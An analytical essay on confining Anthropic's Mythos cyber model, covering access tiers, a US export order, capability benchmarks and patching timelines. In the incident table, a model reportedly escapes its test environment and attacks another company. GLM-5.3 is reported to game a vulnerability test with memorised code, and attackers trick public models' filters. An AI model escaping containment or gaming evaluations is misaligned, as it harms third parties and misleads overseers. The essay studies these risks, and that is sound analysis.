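That is surprisingly broad access for a tier that Anthropic reserves for tests of systems such as power grids and flight software. Under its own guide, new applicants don't qualify just by operating critical infrastructure. Some Glasswing members may have little need for the most dangerous techniques, and Anthropic could move them to a lower tier while letting them keep Mythos.

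Defense Access could become much larger. In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If 200,000 people had direct access and leaked it at the same 0.1% rate, there would be about 200 leaks a year. Products could meet some of this demand, but not the demand from people who need to ask their own questions.

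Account security can limit the damage. If each leak were a stolen API key that stopped working after seven days, about four of those 200 leaks would be open at any time. But a dishonest member with a valid login could keep misusing the model until Anthropic noticed. The labs can therefore safely give more people access only if they also get better at detecting misuse, or if the classifiers in the lower tiers keep blocking it.

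### Defenders who still miss out

Independent researchers can use Mythos through Defense Access, but Anthropic doesn't let individuals apply for Red Team Access. A freelancer who finds flaws and proves they are exploitable may therefore get less help than an employee of a testing company. OpenAI, by contrast, lets individuals apply for Red.

Small testing firms can apply to Anthropic's Red Team tier without an accreditation if their business registration is at least a year old and they have two certified testers and evidence of recent work, such as a client reference. A new two-person company with one certified tester would not qualify, however skilled its staff. These rules probably keep out some fake companies like those criminals used to obtain Brute Ratel, a penetration-testing tool, but they also favour established firms.

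Access also depends on where an organisation buys the model. For now, customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock can join the Cyber Verification Program only if they have a data retention exemption, because Bedrock doesn't support the human review of safety alerts that Anthropic requires.

Open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access, but volunteers may not have time to run scans and sort through the results. In October Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. Maintainers get findings without learning how to direct the model. This is a good use of embedded deployment, because many maintainers need working fixes more than direct access to a model.

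### The June order on foreign nationals

Foreign organisations also depend on US policy. A June 2026 order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government did not publish the order at the time, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order (3)* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent it.

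According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models. The order applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

The order relied on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security, and on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using such grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

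Treating API access as an export was also new. The Commerce Department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if the customer receives no source code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

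On 26 June a second letter exempted selected partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Nordqvist (2026), in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*, notes that the government did not explain how it chose the partners, which included many Fortune 500 companies. The department withdrew the original order four days later.

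During the shutdown, Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept using the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA lost its access (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). After the government lifted the export controls, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to US organisations first and said it would work with the government on access for international partners (MLex, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

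Foreign applicants now seem to have a better chance of getting access. Anthropic accepts passports and national identity cards for Defense Access, which suggests applicants don't have to be American. But the US government helps review the top tier, and it could issue another order. OpenAI faces similar pressure. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

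Embedded deployment might not protect foreign customers from another order. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, the June order's reasoning could extend to foreign customers who receive AI outputs remotely. A French hospital could then need a licence to receive a patch that Mythos wrote. On a narrower reading, the government was worried only about the models' offensive output, so products that return fixes would be less likely to be restricted.

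### Do a few vendors gain too much power?

Early access gives some security companies a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike spent months learning to build a harness around Mythos Preview while most of its competitors had no access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that OpenAI allows to build its cyber models into products and services. The last three were also Glasswing launch partners, so both labs have favoured some of the same large vendors.

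The labs also have a commercial interest in these decisions. Axios points out that selective access lets them limit dangerous capabilities and still make money from them, at a time when both are considering selling shares to the public. Anthropic has a further conflict of interest because it sells Claude Security and also decides which other vendors may build products on Mythos. It must approve each outside product separately, and it can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

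One reply is that the labs have opened applications to more companies. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that ArmorCode, a security vendor that wasn't one of Glasswing's original named partners, joined the older verification programme in August. Anthropic now aims to decide on new products and managed services in about a week. This makes it easier for later vendors to get access, but Glasswing's members have already spent months learning how to use Mythos.

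CrowdStrike's results suggest that a small vendor with a good harness and a publicly available model could still compete, if the harness matters more than the model. But CrowdStrike compared different harnesses on the same class of model, so its figures don't show how a small vendor without Mythos would do against a large one with both Mythos and a good harness.

Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations when it launched Glasswing, and in August it created the $35 million fund of Claude credits described earlier. The fund is generous, since it would pay for 875,000 scans at the estimated $40 each. But the credits can be spent only on Claude, so they make open-source defenders more dependent on Anthropic, and they don't directly pay volunteers to check findings or write safe fixes.

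Anthropic has identified those human tasks as the bottleneck. In October it acknowledged that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

This money doesn't change who decides on access. Under the October rules, Anthropic still decides who gets into the lower tiers, and it reviews the top tier with the US government. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be the best home for large security projects like it.

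## Does confinement matter if attackers can get similar models elsewhere?

An attacker who can't use Mythos will use the next best thing, which might be an open-weight model, a public model with its filters tricked, or a stolen account. Confinement therefore prevents only the attacks that would succeed with the confined model and fail with the substitute. How many there are depends on how much better the confined model is, how long it stays better, and how many attackers need the difference. As a rough formula:

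attacks prevented = *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *T*

*N* is the number of attacks attempted each month by people denied access to the model. *p*₁ is the share that would succeed with the model, *p*₂ is the share that succeed with the best substitute, and *T* is the number of months until a substitute matches the model.

If attackers make 100 attempts a month and would succeed 30% of the time with the confined model but only 10% with a substitute, confinement prevents 120 successful attacks over a six-month lead. If the substitute succeeds 28% of the time, confinement prevents only 12. Nobody has measured these rates for real attacks, but several groups have measured how far apart the models are.

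### How far ahead is Mythos?

In September 2026 the American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published its Cyber Weapon Index, for which it tested 18 American and Chinese models as attackers. Each model controlled a real computer and tried to take over a live, defended company network, issuing commands one at a time with no special tools. The firm scored the models using the network's logs and ignored the models' own reports of what they had done, according to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026).

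The index averages two scores. The attack score measures how far a model got, from scanning the network to taking full administrative control, both with a stolen employee login and without one. The research score measures how well the model found vulnerabilities in compiled programs. The table gives six of the 18 results.

| Rank | Model | Research score | Attack score | Index | Furthest point reached |
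|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 | Full control |
| 2 | Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 | Full control |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 | Other machines on the network |
| 6 | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 27 | 47 | 37 | Full control |
| 8 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 23 | 45 | 34 | Other machines on the network |
| 15 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 | First entry to the network |

Four models took full control at least once, but only Mythos did so without a login. One of the four was GLM-5.2, which attackers can already download, so an attacker with a stolen password could sometimes use it to take full control.

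The ranking also changed when Booz Allen connected Claude Sonnet, a weak model, to an attack harness that supplied tools, memory and feedback. Booz Allen found that the pair rivalled Mythos. The model had ranked 15th, 67 points behind the leader, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen gives no score for the pair and did not test Chinese or open-weight models with equally good harnesses. A harness probably helps more with carrying out an attack than with finding an unknown flaw, a task on which Sonnet 5 scored zero.

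An attacker also needs a model that will comply. Booz Allen asked OpenAI's general model to attack while avoiding detection, and it refused. OpenAI's cyber-tuned model carried out the same task. But the model most likely to comply isn't always the most capable. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 12 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on the index.

Booz Allen forecast in September that most models would match Mythos's full attack within six months. By the 28 October update of its *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), three of the 30 models covered had done so, and Claude Opus 5 had taken first place. GLM-5.3-Flash, which people can run on their own computers without a provider monitoring its use, had raised the best Chinese attack score from 47 to 70. American models kept a clear lead in finding vulnerabilities.

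Three of 30 is far short of "most", but the forecast period runs until March. Booz Allen could gain from alarming readers, because it launched a product for defending against AI attackers on the same day as the index (Booz Allen, 2026).

### Could smaller models have found the same flaws?

If small models could have found the same flaws as Mythos Preview unaided, confining Mythos would protect very little. Aisle reproduced many of the published findings with smaller models, but reproducing a finding is easier than discovering a flaw because the tester already knows that the flaw exists and roughly where it is.

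Booz Allen's vulnerability tests give some idea of how much that knowledge matters. In the first test, the firm planted a flaw in a small program, and leading open and closed models from the US and China scored close to the maximum. The second used a real, previously unknown flaw inside a large software library. Nine leading models scored zero. One model examined the right component but classified it as safe. Only Anthropic's leading models identified the flaw, and only Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it.

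This is one flaw in one library, so it doesn't show how many of Mythos's thousands of findings other models could not have made. It is consistent with both sides of the dispute, since small models can recognise a flaw when shown the right code, and a confined model's advantage lies in searching a large program for it. Attackers can narrow that advantage by splitting a program into pieces and running a cheap model on each one, but this produces many more false alarms.

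Tests on open-source code can also overstate a model's ability. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in such code and asked the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model remembered from its training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. A model that remembers the original code can spot what has changed, but it couldn't do this with private code such as a bank's payroll program. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so it inflates the scores of both open and closed models.

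GLM-5.3 did better than any earlier open-weight model in Irregular's attack simulations, which don't depend on remembering code in this way. It refused none of the 13 scenarios and completed three at least once.

### How long does the lead last?

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by matching an open-weight model to a closed model that performs about as well, then counting the months between their releases. The UK's AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

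Epoch AI, the research group that ran the Firefox experiment, combined several cyber benchmarks into one index. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162, and Mythos Preview scored 165. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate from these scores that GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months, but warn that some scores are based on only a few tests.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
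|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated company network | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, March and April 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, three newer networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights published November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | About 5 months |

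The last row matters most for embedded deployment. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) describes the first open-weight model to reach that level on these tests, which simulate networks with stronger security than the July network. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's maker, Moonshot AI, had tried to prevent this by removing hacking data before it published the weights.

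By this measure, anyone could download a model equally capable of attacks about three months after Claude Security switched to Mythos 5 in August, and a month or two after Tenable's product went on sale in October.

How far open models lag depends on the skill. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July, British and American government testers gave the earlier Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of turning a known vulnerability into a complete exploit. An open model can therefore keep up at moving through a network while lagging at exploit writing, so someone deciding what to confine should consider the skill that spreads slowest as well as the one that spreads fastest.

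Closed models have also advanced. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest simulation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, solved its hardest network in every completed run, although nobody had deliberately built a route through it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. On Epoch's index, the leading closed models score 171, 11 points above GLM-5.3.

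A lab can renew its lead by putting a newer model into the product, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.2. Once attackers can download a model as capable as the older Mythos 5, strict limits on Mythos 5 mostly inconvenience defenders. Anthropic might still have reason to confine Mythos 5 if it finds flaws that Kimi K3.1 Pro misses. AISI's network simulations don't directly measure whether it does.

*T* may be somewhat longer than these lags, because attackers need time to adopt a new model. *The Defenders Window*, by the British risk consultancy LRQA, describes a period when less skilled attackers are still learning to use what they have. Price won't delay them for long. At list prices, one full run of AISI's July simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Distillation could shorten the lag further.

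### Which attackers need a restricted model?

The attacks on record mostly involved models that confinement would not have kept from anyone.

| Case | What happened | Model and access |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, reported in autumn 2025 | AI carried out almost the whole campaign | Claude, as an ordinary hosted service |
| Accounts banned by Anthropic, March 2025 to March 2026 | 832 accounts broke its cyber rules | Anthropic's hosted models |
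| Misuse of enterprise accounts, reported in 2026 | Intruders used customers' credentials | Anthropic's hosted models, through stolen access |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | A model escaped its test environment and attacked another company | OpenAI's own model, with no human attacker |
| Government organisations in an Asian country, August 2026 | Suspected Chinese state actors reportedly used autonomous tools | Not named by Booz Allen |
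| PaperCut campaign, 2026 | AI agents built an exploit and helped compromise at least 440 servers | A cheap open-weight model |

Anthropic drew the 832 accounts from its automated safeguards and investigations, so the figure leaves out anyone it failed to notice and anyone using open-weight models. Even so, many would-be attackers evidently chose a hosted service that could monitor and ban them, probably because it was better or easier to use.

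Nobody has publicly linked a criminal attack to Mythos, and the Discord group that reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview used it to build websites. This is equally consistent with confinement working, with attackers not needing Mythos, and with attackers having used it for exploits that nobody could trace to it.

Most attackers don't seem to need new vulnerabilities. Sanabria (2026) argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that years-old vulnerabilities still give attackers plenty to exploit, and that criminals avoid extra work unless they are forced to do it. Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* says that attackers still commonly get in by abusing trust in employees, suppliers and legitimate software. For an attacker who can log in with a bought password, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are nearly equal.

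Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) counted 215 vulnerabilities under active attack in the first half of the year, 34% more than a year earlier. It found that attackers mostly used AI to add to their existing methods rather than replace them. *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers research that found AI identifying flaws, writing commands and carrying out parts of intrusions. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that researchers increasingly worry about cheaper models because they can do more of this work than they could a year ago.

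At the other extreme, the strongest state hacking groups have their own exploit developers. A restricted model would save them time and let them attack more targets, but they can break into well-defended networks without it. The gap between restricted models and those available elsewhere is most likely to be decisive for attackers in between: ransomware groups with money and patience but nobody who can find a new flaw, smaller states, and capable individuals working alone.

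I know of no count of them, and a small number wouldn't be reassuring. The PaperCut operator reached 395 named organisations in one campaign.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

A lead over attackers helps defenders only if they use it. Glasswing's partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities by July. But Anthropic's June update doesn't include the number of patches the partners had shipped, and the later example of one unusually large Palo Alto Networks release doesn't show what share of the flaws remained open.

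If 129,000 flaws were spread evenly over about 200 partners, each would have about 645 to fix. A team that fixed 20 a week would need about 32 weeks, longer than any lag in the table, even if the model found no more flaws. The real burden is uneven, because Anthropic got its count from a limited number of partners and a large software company has far more programmers than an open-source project.

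Many partners now also use Mythos to write patches and to check new code before release, so that fewer flaws reach users. These checks may turn out to be the most valuable use of the lead over attackers, because a flaw fixed before release needs no disclosure or update. Other efforts, such as CrowdStrike's scans of open-source products, also require someone to review and repair each real flaw.

Patches also have to reach users. Booz Allen reported in March that security teams took weeks to roll them out, while intruders in 2025 needed under 30 minutes on average to spread from the first machine they entered (ExecutiveBiz summarises the report). A published patch can also help attackers write an exploit that works against users who haven't installed it.

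### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose defenders use a confined model to find 200 serious flaws a month in widely used software. After six months, attackers get a model that can find the same 1,200. If each flaw takes *d* months to go from discovery to an installed fix, defenders will have fixed 200 × (6 − *d*) of them when attackers get their model.

The last column shows the chance that, if an organisation's software contains 12 of these flaws picked at random, all 12 are fixed in time.

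| Time from discovery to installed fix | Flaws fixed | Flaws still open | Chance that all 12 are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1,150 | 50 | 60% |
| 1 month | 1,000 | 200 | 11% |
| 3 months | 600 | 600 | 0.02% |
| 6 months | 0 | 1,200 | 0% |

With fast patching, the six months help defenders a great deal. At three months per fix, defenders have still repaired half the flaws, but almost every organisation still has at least one. The last column understates how well defenders are protected, since an attacker often needs several flaws in combination and other protections may stop the attack. But it shows how an industry could fix thousands of vulnerabilities and see little change in how often attackers get in.

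Slow patching also makes the result depend much more on the length of the lead, which AISI's July range put at four to seven months. If a fix takes one month, defenders close 600 flaws with a four-month lead and 1,200 with a seven-month lead. If a fix takes three months, the figures are 200 and 800.

Finding more flaws doesn't help maintainers who already have more than they can fix. If they can fix only 50 a month, and each fix takes a month to reach users, users receive 250 fixes in six months, however many flaws the model finds. Reports of the remaining flaws pile up in a backlog that an intruder could steal.

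Embedded products can improve these numbers. A scanner that returns a tested patch saves maintainers the slowest part of their work, and a product can reach thousands of organisations that would never learn to prompt the model themselves. By this measure, a vendor that shortens *d* from three months to one helps defenders as much as a lab that extends its lead by two months.

### Would an open Mythos have been a disaster?

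Arguments about confinement often depend on what would happen if a model leaked. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". In early autumn the AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied that if Anthropic had accidentally published its weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought a leak would have caused more incidents and sped up existing trends, without any sudden break.

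He cited GLM-5.3 as evidence. He considered it as capable as Mythos and saw little public sign of harm, even though anyone had been able to download it for over a month. Defenders had also gained from open models. Hugging Face's responders turned to GLM-5.2 when they could not use frontier models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

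A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, including some in PHP and the code-hosting software GitLab. People in the industry called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, mostly stands by his view but admits to being nervous about it. He notes that finding an exploit is only one of several steps in an attack. To use Epoch's Firefox exploit, for instance, an attacker would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website. He also thinks "fine" understates the expensive repairs ahead.

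Lambert's test began later than he assumed, because GLM-5.3 scores below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index and the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 in AISI's simulations became downloadable only in November. A few quiet weeks in September are little evidence of what would happen with a stronger model over a longer period.

Lambert's argument is also weak because confinement gave defenders a head start. Glasswing's partners had been using Mythos Preview for months by the time GLM-5.3 appeared. If Mythos Preview had leaked in April, attackers and defenders would have got it on the same day. Attackers would then have had the easier task because, as one critic of open releases told The Next Web, they can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Confinement may partly explain the calm that Lambert observed.

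That reply works only if defenders had fixed a good share of the flaws they found. If most were still open in September, the head start can't explain the calm, and Lambert's account that attackers have easier ways in and few need a better model becomes more convincing. Anthropic and its partners could largely settle the question by publishing how many of the 129,000 vulnerabilities had a fix, and how many users had installed it, on the day each comparable open model came out.
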